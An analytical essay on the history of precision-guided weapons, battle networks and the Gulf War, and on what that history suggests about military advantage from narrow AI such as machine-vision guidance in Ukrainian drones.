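# The precision-strike revolution as a precedent for military advantage from narrow AI

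## What the precision-strike revolution was and why it is compared with AI

The precision-strike revolution was a change in how the United States fights wars. Between the early 1970s and 1991, the American armed forces combined weapons that steer themselves to a target, sensors that cover a wide area, and the command posts and radio links that turn sensor readings into orders to strike. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition used an early form of this combination against Iraq, which had occupied Kuwait, and destroyed an army of hundreds of thousands in about six weeks. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) puts the coalition's losses at 240 of its 795,000 troops, a historically low rate.

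The war comes up in arguments about military AI because each machine in the winning force could do only one job. A guided bomb could not plan a raid, and a radar aircraft could not decide which division to attack first. Some writers infer that if such limited machines could help win a war with so few losses, limited AI might too. Others draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that Iraq lost because its equipment was decades behind, so the country with the most capable and most general AI will beat everyone else.

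### From the first guided weapons to the Gulf War

A guided munition is a bomb, shell, missile or torpedo that corrects its path after release, unlike a rifle bullet, which misses if it is badly aimed. Torpedoes that detected the noise of a submarine and turned towards it were among the first to work in combat.

In *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (2007), Barry Watts, a retired US Air Force officer who became a defence analyst, dates those first successes to 1943. German submarines began firing sound-homing torpedoes in March of that year. In May an American patrol aircraft sank a German submarine with a homing torpedo called the Mark 24, which by 1945 was credited with sinking 37 submarines and damaging 18 more. In September fifteen German bombers attacked the Italian fleet, each carrying a Fritz X, a glide bomb that a crewman steered by radio while watching it fall.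 Two of the bombs hit and sank the battleship *Roma*. Small numbers of experimental weapons achieved these striking results, but Watts judges that they had no major influence on the outcome of the war, which radar affected far more.

The next step came in Vietnam with the laser-guided bomb, which flies towards a spot of laser light that an aircrew holds on the target. When North Vietnam invaded the South in the spring of 1972, American aircraft used these bombs to bring down bridges that the invasion depended on. Between February 1972 and February 1973 they dropped more than 10,500 across Southeast Asia. Nearly half were direct hits, and over two-thirds landed within 25 feet of the aim point, whereas unguided bombs typically missed heavily defended targets by hundreds of feet. The US Seventh Air Force had only six laser pods that let crews guide these bombs with reasonable safety over the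 best-defended areas, and it reorganised its daylight raids there to use and protect them.

The Air Force then took almost two decades to put guided bombs at the centre of its plans. Watts attributes the delay more to the beliefs of its fighter pilots, who prized individual skill in dive-bombing, than to any fault in the bombs.

Guided missiles for air combat were still immature during the Vietnam War. American crews tried to fire the radar-guided Sparrow missile 612 times and shot down 56 aircraft, according to figures collected in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions* (Watts, 2006). The missile's electronics used vacuum tubes and hand-soldered joints. In 1991, a version with solid-state electronics performed the same task and scored at least 24 kills in 44 attempts.

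During the 1970s civilian officials in the Pentagon took over from the Air Force as the main American thinkers about guided weapons. The Soviet army had far more tanks than NATO, and these officials wanted a way to stop it without nuclear weapons. A 1975 study for the Pentagon proposed that conventional weapons with "near zero miss" could often replace nuclear ones. In 1978 William Perry, then the Pentagon's head of research, set up a programme called Assault Breaker, in which airborne radar would find tank columns far behind the front and missiles would release small guided weapons over them. By the end of 1982 tests had shown that the idea could work. Small Wars Journal places this work within Perry's "Second Offset Strategy", where an offset is an attempt to make up for an enemy's larger numbers with better technology. Soviet officers, who called such a system a reconnaissance-strike complex,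 took the idea at least as seriously as the Americans did. By 1984 the chief of their General Staff was writing that such weapons would bring conventional forces closer to nuclear ones in destructive effect.

### Networks and kill chains

A guided weapon is of little use if its user doesn't know where the target is. A battle network is the set of sensors, communication links and command posts that find a target and pass its location to whoever will strike it. Watts traces the first modern example to the Battle of Britain in 1940, when radar stations tracked incoming German raids and the Royal Air Force used the tracks to send fighters to meet them. The fighters' guns were unguided, so working battle networks are slightly older than working guided weapons. According to Breaking Defense (2016), the American defence official Robert Work told an Air Force audience that the service had built the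 world's first "offensive battle network" by 1991.

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts, 2013) describes an attack from the first night of the Gulf War that shows most of these steps. Intelligence sources had identified a telephone exchange in central Baghdad. The daily written order assigning missions gave the building to an F-117, an aircraft shaped to avoid detection by radar. The pilot found the building with an infrared sight, held a laser on it and guided a single bomb to the aim point. The remaining step was to check whether the exchange still worked.

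Although the bombs were new, Watts remarks that American forces chose targets in essentially the same way as their bombers had in the Second World War. This slow process was adequate for fixed targets such as telephone exchanges, but American forces had almost no success against Iraq's mobile missile launchers, which could fire and drive off. Watts concludes that most of the parts of a reconnaissance-strike complex were present in 1991 but did not yet work together well enough to hit fleeting targets. His conclusion is more cautious than Work's and seems better, since a network that could pass targets along quickly enough should have caught at least some of the launchers.

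### Two decades almost alone

American leaders still drew large conclusions from the victory. Malkasian records that Admiral Bill Owens, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought new technology made American victory "inevitable". Over the following decade, the armed forces rebuilt themselves around guided weapons. These made up under 8 per cent of the munitions used in the 1991 air campaign and more than 60 per cent in the 2003 campaign against Iraq. Laser-guided bombs need clear air, but from 1999 American bombers could also drop satellite-guided bombs, which work through cloud.

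Other countries did not copy all this as quickly as many observers in the early 1990s expected. In 2013, Watts still called long-range precision strike "a virtual monopoly of the U.S. military". By "long-range" he means that the strike depends on a network able to find a target and direct a weapon to it within minutes, however far the weapon flies. When a crew in Nevada uses a drone over Pakistan to fire at a Taliban leader, the strike counts as long-range. The attack on the Baghdad telephone exchange counts as short-range because it did not depend on such a network.

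The monopoly has since weakened. Greg Grant, a former Pentagon official, said that cost was the main reason the United States kept it for so long, and that Work argued in 2014 that China in particular was catching up (*Interview with Greg Grant*, Manea 2025).

A revolution in military affairs is a change in technology, organisation and method that makes earlier ways of fighting obsolete. The usual example is the German blitzkrieg of 1939 and 1940. Several armies had tanks, but the Germans grouped theirs in fast formations, separate from soldiers on foot, and planned campaigns around their speed. Daniels (2022), in *The AI “Revolution in Military Affairs”*, traces the American use of the idea to Andrew Marshall, for decades the head of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, who adapted it from Soviet writings. Marshall held that technology only makes a revolution possible, and that the revolution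 itself requires new ways of operating and often new organisations. Watts is unsure whether precision strike counts as a revolution. He thinks a change that had been under way for six decades when he wrote could as easily be called evolution, but he has no doubt that war in which most weapons hit differs profoundly from war in which most of them miss.

### Narrow machines and general people

Narrow AI is built for one bounded task, and its users cannot apply it to unrelated work. For example, software that marks vehicles in drone video cannot draft the order to attack them. A general AI agent plans and acts over many steps across a wide range of tasks, including ones it was not built for. If spare parts keep arriving late, such an agent might search the depots' records, write a program to compare them and draft new delivery schedules. The same agent might also translate a captured manual.

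Some of the weapons of 1991 were more autonomous than one might expect, though they were not AI in the present sense. Watts points out that the Sidewinder, a small air-to-air missile in American service since the 1950s, is entirely autonomous once it leaves the aircraft, and the pilot cannot call it back. Its autonomy is narrow because it has very few actions to choose from.

The force as a whole, however, included several hundred thousand people who could plan, improvise and notice when a plan was going wrong. Strictly speaking, then, the precedent is for narrow machines used by people with general intelligence, not for narrow machines alone.

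A decisive edge is an advantage large enough to settle a campaign with few losses to the side that holds it. The coalition had one in the 1991 Gulf War. German bomber crews in 1943 had a guided bomb that could sink a battleship, and their enemies had little to match it, but it did not give them a decisive edge.

### Two lessons from one war

Work became US Deputy Secretary of Defense in 2014 and adopted a policy close to the first lesson, which he called the Third Offset. The reasoning was that if the United States had gained its military advantage from battle networks full of single-purpose machines, and China and Russia were now building such networks too, it could pull ahead again by putting narrow AI into every part of its own. In 2018 CNAS, the think tank where he then worked, quoted him as saying that the military was "looking for narrow AI systems" and was not talking about weapons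 with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work (CNAS 2018).

In *An extract from the chapter AI, Autonomy, and the Third Offset Strategy*, Work expects AI to provide an advantage through speed. He describes sensors that recognise objects without sending raw data back to a processing centre. Other programs search incoming reports for patterns or suggest courses of action to a commander, and weapons in flight report what they encounter to the salvo behind them. Each step of the kill chain gets shorter, so the whole force can act again before the enemy has finished reacting. Work expects the software to make mistakes, and requires only that it decide faster than people do and no worse. The first side to make it work, he writes, "may gain a decisive edge" in a major conventional war. This was a forecast about networks that did not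 yet exist. He also doubts that the edge would last as long as the earlier ones, since AI is a commercial technology that any rival can pursue.

The best-known statement of the second lesson is in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to show how decisive a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can be. He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human scientists, could compress decades of weapons research into a few years, so a lead of one to three years in AI could be as decisive as the coalition's lead over Iraq.

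Work and Aschenbrenner can agree on the facts of the 1991 Gulf War, but Work emphasizes the kind of machine that won and Aschenbrenner emphasizes how far ahead the winning side was. These readings are partly compatible, since narrow machines may have been enough precisely because Iraq was so far behind. But they lead to different policies. On Work's reading, a government should spread modest, dependable software through its existing forces. On Aschenbrenner's, that effort matters much less than reaching superintelligence first. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on the risks of AI, rejects the race itself. He argues in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that "the only winners will be machines" if the United States and China race to AGI.

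Military planners face this choice now. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) advises the US military to use AI to support mass, deception, resilience against cyberattack, and mission command, the practice of leaving subordinates free to decide how to carry out an order. This advice concerns ways of fighting as much as software, in keeping with Marshall's thinking.

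The 1991 Gulf War's value as evidence in this dispute depends partly on what produced the coalition's advantage. Biddle argues that the new weapons did so well because Iraqi errors gave them openings, and that against a more skilful army, coalition losses with the same weapons would have matched or exceeded pre-war forecasts. If he is right, a lead in technology is worth much less against a competent opponent than either lesson assumes. It also matters which parts of the kill chain people carried out, because software would have to take over those parts or they would continue at human speed.

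The American lead lasted far longer than observers in the early 1990s expected, but it rested on satellites, aircraft and long practice, which are harder to copy than a program. Even with that lead, the Gulf War had a political outcome that Biddle calls disappointing. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly argues that several of the limits on turning military power into political results would remain even with weapons that only AGI could devise.

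The comparison also assumes that AI is the same kind of technology as a guided bomb. AI may be closer to a general-purpose technology like electricity, which spreads through the whole economy and improves many other technologies. In that case, much of its military effect could come from its use in factories, laboratories and offices, and the Gulf War offers very little guidance about such effects.

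## How guidance made one weapon do the work of many

Guidance is the easiest part of the American advantage to measure, because the number of bombs or shells needed to hit a target captures most of its contribution.

Once a crew has released an unguided bomb, nobody can correct its path. If the aircraft was flying slightly too fast, or the wind is stronger than forecast, the bomb drifts further off its line for as long as it falls. In a guided munition, a sensor measures the gap between where the weapon is heading and where it should be heading, and fins or a rudder turn the weapon to close that gap. This cycle repeats until impact, many times a second in most weapons. Mistakes made at release therefore matter little, as long as the weapon has enough time and turning power left to correct them.

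A person can do the measuring and correcting, as the bomber's crewman did with the Fritz X. Hallion, in *Precision Guided Munitions and the New Era of Warfare*, even counts Japan's kamikaze aircraft as precision weapons, since they worked much like later anti-ship missiles. Of about 2,800 attackers, 14 per cent survived the defences and hit a ship. Engineers found several ways to get the same steering without a pilot on board.

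### What each kind of guidance needs

The homing torpedoes of 1943 steered by sound. Underwater microphones around the torpedo's body picked up propeller noise, and the rudder turned the torpedo towards the louder side. The target had to be noisy, and the torpedo had to be fairly slow so that its own noise didn't drown out the target's. A submarine could escape by slowing down, and Allied ships towed noisemakers that drew German torpedoes away. The US Army later tried homing by sound on land. Watts describes a missile carrying thirteen small anti-tank weapons that used sound to find vehicles in a moving column and then steered for their weakest points.

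The light detector in a laser-guided bomb's nose is divided into four quarters. If the laser light reflected from the target falls mostly on one quarter, the fins steer the bomb until all four receive the same amount. Somebody has to keep the laser on the target until the bomb lands. In Vietnam crews dropped 78 per cent of these bombs from F-4D fighters in a dive, and they had to find the target by eye first. The guidance fails if cloud, smoke or dust blocks the laser light, or if something forces the crew to take the beam away early.

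In television guidance, a camera in the weapon's nose sends the crew a picture, and they select a patch with strong contrast, such as a dark doorway in a white wall. The electronics then steer to keep that patch in the centre of the picture. This needs no beam, so the aircraft can leave. The method needs daylight and a target that stands out, and drifting smoke or a moving shadow can pull the lock off the target. Infrared cameras form their picture from heat, so they work at night, but they have trouble when the target and the ground are at the same temperature, which often happens around dawn and dusk.

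A weapon with inertial guidance steers towards stored coordinates without sensing the target. Instruments inside it measure every turn and change of speed, and a computer adds these up from a known starting point to work out the weapon's position. The error to be corrected is the distance between the weapon's path and the path to the coordinates. An enemy cannot jam the instruments, but their small inaccuracies accumulate. Watts notes that the first version of the US Army's ATACMS missile, which had only inertial guidance, was not very accurate at its full range of 165 kilometres. Signals from navigation satellites stop the inaccuracies from accumulating and work in the dark and through cloud, but an enemy can jam them. With or without these signals, the weapon will fly to its coordinates even if the target has moved or the coordinates were entered incorrectly.

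The Tomahawk, a long-range American cruise missile, entered service before satellite navigation was widely available, and its inertial system drifted too far over a long flight. Its designers corrected the drift in two ways. At chosen points on the route, a radar measured the rise and fall of the ground below, and a computer searched a stored height map for a strip with the same profile. Closer to the target, a camera photographed the ground, and the computer reduced the photograph to a coarse grid of light and dark squares. It then shifted the grid across a stored image to find the best match, and the size of the shift showed how far off course the missile was.

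This scene matching was an early form of machine vision, though the missile could recognise only places that planners had prepared images of in advance. Open water and flat desert have no useful height profile, and snow or fresh bomb damage can spoil a match. Ukraine's long-range drones now navigate in a similar way. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), onboard software compares roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images to find the drone's position when satellite signals are jammed or faked.

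### From accuracy to number of rounds

The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half the weapons land. It also gives the chance P that a weapon lands within any other distance R of the aim point:

P = 1 − 2^(−(R/CEP)²)

The formula assumes that misses centre on the aim point, and that sideways and range errors are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. Under these assumptions, the chance of landing outside a circle of radius R halves each time R² grows by CEP². Half the weapons land outside a circle with a radius of one CEP. At two CEPs, R² is four times CEP², so the chance has halved four times, and one weapon in sixteen lands outside the circle and 94 per cent land inside.

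Watts gives figures for a 155-millimetre artillery shell, which has a lethal radius of about 50 metres. An unguided shell fired at a target 30 kilometres away has a CEP of 260 metres. The formula gives each shell a 2.5 per cent chance of landing close enough. The chance that every shell misses is 0.975 raised to the power of the number fired, so a battery needs about 90 shells for a 90 per cent chance that at least one lands close enough.

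The US Army developed a guidance kit that screws into the nose of the same shell in place of the fuze and corrects the shell's path by satellite navigation. The kit reduces the CEP to 30 metres, which gives one shell an 85 per cent chance of success and two shells together a 98 per cent chance.

In this example, accuracy improved by a factor of almost nine, and the number of shells needed fell by a factor of 45. As long as the CEP is much larger than the lethal radius, halving the CEP cuts the number of rounds to about a quarter. The benefit shrinks once most rounds already land within the lethal radius.

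Adding explosive is a poor substitute for improving accuracy. Only the ratio of R to CEP matters in the formula, so doubling the lethal radius has the same effect as halving the CEP. But the radius of a blast grows roughly with the cube root of the charge, so doubling it takes about eight times as much explosive. The 1975 proposal to replace many nuclear weapons with accurate conventional ones relied on the same arithmetic.

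The figure of 90 shells is only a rough guide. The calculation treats each shell's miss as independent, but a wrong wind forecast pushes a whole salvo the same way, so all 90 shells can miss together. However, an observer who watches the first shells land and radios corrections can reduce the number needed. The formula also treats everything within 50 metres as destroyed and everything beyond as untouched, which is unrealistic for tanks. A guided bomb whose detector fails may land hundreds of metres away, a miss that would be practically impossible under the bell curve.

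### Bombs per target

By Watts's figures, just over two-thirds of the laser-guided bombs dropped in Southeast Asia in 1972 and early 1973 landed within 25 feet of the aim point. That share implies a CEP of just under 20 feet for all the bombs. Hallion gives a similar figure, an average error of less than 20 feet. These figures cover only bombs that crews dropped, so they leave out the days when cloud hid the target.

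Hallion's most striking case from that campaign is the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam, which American aircraft had attacked for seven years with heavy losses. On 13 May 1972, four flights of F-4s brought it down with laser-guided bombs.

Writers on air power often quote a table of the number of bombs needed per target in successive wars. Hallion's version counts the unguided 2,000-pound bombs that aircraft at medium altitude would need to drop for a 90 per cent chance of hitting a target of 60 by 100 feet.

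| War | CEP (feet) | Bombs needed | Aircraft needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 3,300 | 9,070 | 3,024 |
| Korea | 1,000 | 1,100 | 550 |
| Vietnam | 400 | 176 | 44 |

These numbers were calculated, not counted from actual raids. Between the last two rows, the CEP falls from 1,000 feet to 400 and the number of bombs falls from 1,100 to 176, which is exactly 1,100 times the square of 0.4. The first row fits less well, since the same scaling would give about 12,000 bombs.

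But the accuracy assumed for the Second World War is realistic. In the autumn of 1944, only 7 per cent of the bombs dropped by the US Eighth Air Force landed within 1,000 feet of the aim point. Under the formula, that implies a CEP of about 3,100 feet, close to the 3,300 in the table. Some raids were far less accurate. When 47 B-29 bombers attacked the Yawata steelworks in Japan in the summer of 1944, only one of their 376 bombs hit the target area, and it landed 3,700 feet from the aim point.

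Hallion uses a different comparison for 1991. In the Second World War, 108 B-17 bombers had to drop 648 bombs for a 96 per cent chance of two hits on a German power plant measuring 400 by 500 feet. In the Gulf War, he writes, one aircraft with two laser-guided bombs could expect the same result unless a bomb malfunctioned. This comparison is also a calculation. The power plant has more than thirty times the area of the target in the table, so the two comparisons do not belong in one series.

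Comparisons with unguided bombs of the same period give much smaller ratios. Watts cites a 1993 Pentagon panel that found a ton of guided munitions typically replaced 12 to 20 tons of unguided ones for each target destroyed. By then aiming computers had greatly improved ordinary bombing, and Hallion says an aircraft flying low could place an unguided bomb within 30 feet of its target. Iraqi anti-aircraft fire made low flying too dangerous to be routine, and from higher up the same bomb could miss by 160 feet even if the pilot did everything right. The saving from guidance alone is therefore closer to ten or twenty to one than to thousands to one, which is still very large for an air force that has to fly every bomb past enemy guns.

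### Holding a target after the radio link fails

In Ukraine, both sides use large numbers of first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft with four propellers and an explosive charge. A pilot several kilometres away wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera and steers by radio. The drone's guidance depends on this radio link, which a jammer near the target can break.

In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) reports statistics he kept on his team's radio-controlled drones while serving for six months in a Ukrainian FPV unit. The drone hit its intended target and exploded in 43 per cent of sorties, and enemy jamming brought it down in 31 per cent. The success rate falls to between 20 and 30 per cent if it includes missions the team had to decline.

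Machine vision can let a drone steer itself to a target the pilot has chosen. The pilot flies to the area, finds the target, places a cursor on its image and flips a switch. Software then follows the image from frame to frame and steers towards it, much as the television-guided bomb did. The newer software can follow a vehicle as it turns and changes size in the picture, which simple contrast tracking does poorly. A portable jammer typically protects a radius of 200 to 300 metres, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. A drone that locks on from a kilometre away can therefore still reach its target if jamming cuts its radio link.

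The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes such an attack on a warehouse in the village of Borysivka, where a Russian drone team was thought to be hiding. Russian jammers had stopped two attempts with ordinary drones. On the third, the crew used a Bumblebee, a drone supplied by a venture of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. It lost its signal during the dive but still hit the building. Nobody could tell whether it had harmed anyone inside. The technology has improved quickly. By the summer of 2025, the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics had increased the range at which its add-on module could lock onto a target from 400 metres to 2,000, and by the end of that year it had delivered more than 50,000 modules.

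The size of the gain in hit rate is harder to establish. CSIS reports that autonomous final approach raises success from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, and reduces the drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. The study draws on interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell the software. It reports no trial comparing the same crews and drones with and without the software. The 10–20 per cent baseline is also low for a good crew, since operators interviewed for the study put highly skilled pilots at 30–50 per cent. DroneXL (2026) gives a direct-hit rate of over 70 per cent for the Bumblebee, but that number comes from a sales pamphlet.

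Jajcay's count offers a rough check. In about 10 per cent of his team's sorties, the drone reached the target but the charge failed to explode. Counting those as steering successes, the steering worked in about 53 per cent of sorties. If the sorties lost to enemy jamming had done as well as the rest, the figure would have been about 77 per cent. The rates of 70 to 80 per cent are therefore believable, but for a competent team they may mean hitting about one and a half times as often, much less than the threefold or fourfold gain that CSIS describes. The estimate could be too low, because software might also help when a drone drops behind a hill and loses its signal, or when a pilot misses. It could be too high if the jammed targets were the hardest to hit.

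Reports from 2026 suggest that the software now matters a good deal at the front, though few include figures. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, argues that machine guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that Jajcay described. The guidance spread through FPV drones in 2025 and then to larger fixed-wing drones, which began hitting Russian supply convoys steadily in the spring of 2026. However, *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) still puts the typical effectiveness of FPV drones at 20 to 50 per cent, although its Ukrainian data are fragmentary and do not separate drones with the software from those without it.

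Instead of using machine vision, some crews fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can affect and which requires no AI. But the cable can snag, and it prevents the drone from circling or doubling back. In Jajcay's time, ten kilometres of cable roughly doubled the drone's price.

### Where the software fails

The German HX-2 is a strike drone designed around AI guidance, and its record shows how hard these hit rates are to interpret. UNITED24 Media reported that it hit with all 17 launches in a trial at Germany's Munster training area. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania* reported that it hit with 15 of 17 in a US Army exercise there. But Militarnyi, citing the newspaper Die Welt, reported five hits in 14 cases in Ukraine, and blamed unstable video and a limited ability to acquire targets more than Russian defences.

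The Ukrainian figure does not show that machine vision works on a training range but fails in war. According to a German defence ministry presentation described by Kyiv Post, the drones meant for Ukraine lacked the parts needed for AI guidance and target acquisition, and only a quarter could take off in one regiment's frontline tests. With only fourteen cases, five hits are also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 13 to 65 per cent. The manufacturer, Helsing, disputes the criticism and maintains that the HX-2 passed its frontline tests and that the unit involved asked for more than 1,000 more (Helsing, 2026).

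Other weaknesses are better established. Fog, rain, snow and darkness degrade the picture, and both armies use inflatable tanks and other decoys. CSIS found that developers must keep retraining their software as camouflage changes. Ukrainian technicians told the New York Times that weapons with AI tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. The newspaper watched a NORDA drone chase a car through fields for half an hour. The driver could not shake it off, but the chase took place in daylight, at low speed, with one car in view and no trees or power lines in the way.

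### Why steering suits narrow software

Following a locked target is close to an ideal task for narrow AI. The task is the same on every flight, and the error can be measured in each frame as the distance between the target and the point the drone is heading for. Engineers can test the software on recorded video for which they already know the right answer. The software does not need to predict what the enemy will do next week or work out why the target is worth hitting.

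The software can therefore be small. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies were training compact models on limited sets of images so that the models could run on cheap chips inside the drone. The Fourth Law, one of these companies, makes a module in which one algorithm tracks the target, another flies the aircraft, and a neural network continually updates the target's outline. More general intelligence would add little to this part of the attack, and a large model might not fit on the drone.

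The loop steers the weapon toward an aim point that somebody has already chosen. At Borysivka the pilot and his navigator compared the camera picture with a digital map before they agreed on the building. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* states that a human operator makes the final decision on what to attack. Some software has begun to take over part of this work. The New York Times describes a program that searches for a type of stationary target, such as an oil-storage tank, and attacks it with no pilot at the controls. People still choose the type of target and where the drone should look for it.

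Where a weapon hits its target also matters. VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, will usually bring a drone to a tank but cannot guarantee that it strikes a vulnerable spot, so a pilot who still has a signal may adjust its course during the dive. Hitting a vehicle does not always disable it. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* cites data from Ukrainian special forces showing that disabling a heavily protected armoured vehicle takes 10 to 15 FPV drones on average.

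An accurately guided weapon can still do great harm if planners choose the wrong target. In 1991 American planners identified the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad as a command post and aimed precision weapons at it. The weapons hit the bunker and killed several hundred people who were using it as a shelter.

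## How the reconnaissance-strike complex joined sensors, command and weapons

The planners who picked targets in Baghdad were dealing with fixed buildings. A tank column keeps moving after a sensor has measured its position, so an attacker has only minutes to strike it. The reconnaissance-strike complex was an answer to this problem. Watts lists its three parts as guided munitions, wide-area sensors, and automated command and control fast enough for an almost immediate response.

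American planners wanted such a system because of how the Soviet army planned to attack Western Europe. *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, a history of Soviet thinking about these weapons, describes a plan to spread divisions behind the front in several echelons, or waves, so that nuclear strikes could not destroy them together. The first echelon would open gaps in NATO's defences and the others would drive through. By the mid-1970s NATO's commanders doubted that their conventional forces could stop them all. But the later echelons had to travel to the front, and an attack on the way could weaken them.

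### One column, from detection to damage check

The clearest example of the design is Assault Breaker, a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to attack enemy columns.

An aircraft carrying a radar called Pave Mover patrols over friendly territory. Moving vehicles slightly change the frequency of the radar waves they reflect, so a computer can distinguish them from the ground. Hills can hide the vehicles, and the frequency shift disappears if they stop. Civilian lorries on the same road produce a similar shift. Flying further from the front is safer for the crew, but the radar then covers less of the enemy's rear. In *The Military-Technical Revolution*, a 1992 assessment for the Pentagon, Krepinevich (2002) observed that radar aircraft still could not look as deep as commanders wanted without putting themselves at risk.

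The radar data goes to a coordination centre, where computers compare it with reports from other sources, such as receivers that locate enemy radio transmitters. If a radar track and a radio fix agree in place and time, they probably come from the same unit. A matching error can make one column look like two, or give it the wrong identity. Matching was so difficult that DARPA ran a separate project on it. Officials had found more than 50 earlier studies of the problem, but no systematic attempt to build and test a solution.

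Staff at the centre then choose a launcher and order it to fire. They may hesitate over whether the target is worth a missile, or find that the nearest launcher is out of range. DARPA tested two missiles, with ranges of 100 and 120 kilometres.

The missile first flies on inertial guidance towards the column's expected position. Meanwhile the radar aircraft tracks both the missile and the column, and sends the missile corrections. Because one radar measures both, an error in the aircraft's own position shifts both measurements by about the same amount and largely cancels out. DARPA's staff compared this to air defence, in which tracking the target and guiding the missile have to work as one process. If the enemy jams the radio link or drives the aircraft away, the missile can steer only by the original prediction.

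Near the column, the missile opens and releases submunitions, small weapons that each search for their own target. One type glided a few hundred metres above the ground while its heat sensor swept a lane 500 to 1,000 metres wide and typically several kilometres long. When the sensor detected something that resembled a tank, the submunition steered into it. A cheaper type called Skeet fired a metal slug at the tank from about 100 metres away, but it searched an area about 50 times smaller. Heat sensors work less well through cloud and smoke. DARPA also tried submunitions with miniature radars, which work better in both, but they failed their free-fall tests and the agency abandoned them in 1980.

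After the strike, someone has to assess the damage. The radar can show that the column has stopped, but not whether the vehicles are wrecked or their crews are waiting for the attack to end. A wrong guess either wastes another missile or lets the column through. Krepinevich judged that the American ability to assess damage had improved little in several decades.

Each device in the design makes up for the inaccuracy of the one before it. The radar only has to bring the missile close enough for the submunitions to reach the tanks using their own sensors, so it does not have to locate every tank to within a metre.

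Its weakness is that a failure at any step before the hit can save the column. Suppose that detection, identification, launch, course correction and the final search each work nine times in ten, and that their failures are independent. The whole sequence then works about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). Robert Fossum, the DARPA director who approved the programme, worried that it was fragile because it depended on several devices that nobody had tested together in combat.

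### What a delay costs

A column moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres a minute. If ten minutes pass between the radar measurement and the weapon's arrival, the column can be 5 kilometres away. A bomb aimed at the measured position will then miss the column, whether it lands within ten metres of its aim point or within one.

If the staff do not know which way the column has turned, they have to search a circle. Its radius is the speed v multiplied by the delay t, so its area A is:

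A = π(vt)²

After a ten-minute delay, the circle to be searched covers about 79 square kilometres. A submunition that searches a lane one kilometre wide and three kilometres long covers three square kilometres, so searching the whole circle would take at least 26 of them. Halving the delay cuts the area to a quarter, and after a delay of two minutes the circle covers only about three square kilometres, roughly the area one submunition can search.

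Real columns mostly follow roads, so the staff can aim ahead of them. This helps only if the column keeps moving as expected. If it slows from 30 to 24 kilometres an hour just after the measurement, it will be a kilometre short of the predicted point ten minutes later. If it pulls into a wood after one minute, the same prediction will be wrong by 4.5 kilometres.

Some of the delay comes from the weapon's flight. Ignoring air resistance, a ballistic missile takes nearly two and a half minutes to fly 100 kilometres, and the column covers about 1.2 kilometres in that time. A cruise missile flying at 800 kilometres an hour takes seven and a half minutes, while the column covers 3.75 kilometres. Even if the coordination centre took no time, a missile aimed at the column's original position could miss it. If the missile receives a correction 20 seconds before its submunitions begin their search,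 the column moves only about 170 metres in those 20 seconds, which is well within the submunitions' reach.

### Which strikes need a fast network

Watts sorts precision strikes by their need for a fast network because delay can make a strike less effective. Distance would be a poor guide because what counts as long range has changed. Assault Breaker's missiles counted as long-range weapons around 1980, but an F-22 fighter flying high and fast can now release an unpowered glide bomb 70 nautical miles (about 130 kilometres) from its target.

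For a fixed target such as an airfield or a port, a position measured last month is still correct. The attacker can plan slowly and needs only the coordinates and a weapon accurate enough to hit them. Watts expected this kind of strike to spread quickly because the weapons were becoming cheap and many countries sold them. The US Army hoped to buy guidance kits for its artillery shells for less than $3,000 each, while a modern cruise missile cost more than $1 million.

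A time-sensitive target moves or hides, so its known position soon becomes useless. Hitting one requires the whole complex of sensors, command and weapons, as American aircrews found in 1991 when they hunted Iraq's mobile missile launchers. Watts gives the much longer-range example of China's attempt to turn its DF-21 ballistic missile into a weapon against aircraft carriers 1,000 kilometres or more from its coast. A ship moving at 30 knots covers about 9 kilometres in ten minutes, so even a missile that can hit a building 1,000 kilometres away needs fresh information about the ship during its flight.

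This distinction also changes what counts as catching up with the United States. A country that buys accurate missiles can threaten American bases almost at once, but it may need many more years before it can find and hit forces that have left those bases.

### From a planning study to the test range

The 1975 final report of the Long Range Research and Development Planning Program proposed replacing many nuclear weapons with accurate conventional ones. DARPA and the Defense Nuclear Agency funded the work. According to Watts, American policy did not formally adopt the idea until the 2001 Nuclear Posture Review, which placed non-nuclear strike forces alongside nuclear ones. The study led to Assault Breaker much sooner.

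By the mid-1970s the Army and Air Force were working separately on most of the parts, including airborne radars, missiles and submunitions. In 1976 a panel of Pentagon science advisers concluded that combining these parts, or improved versions of them, could stop the Soviet second echelon. Nobody had yet organised a test of the combination. Some DARPA staff had resisted funding such a project because it would mostly connect existing technology, and they thought the agency should be inventing new things.

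In 1978, Perry told Congress that he wanted American forces to be able to see every important target on the battlefield at any time, hit every target they could see and destroy every target they could hit. War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy* describes Assault Breaker as a design to "rip the heart" out of a Soviet conventional attack.

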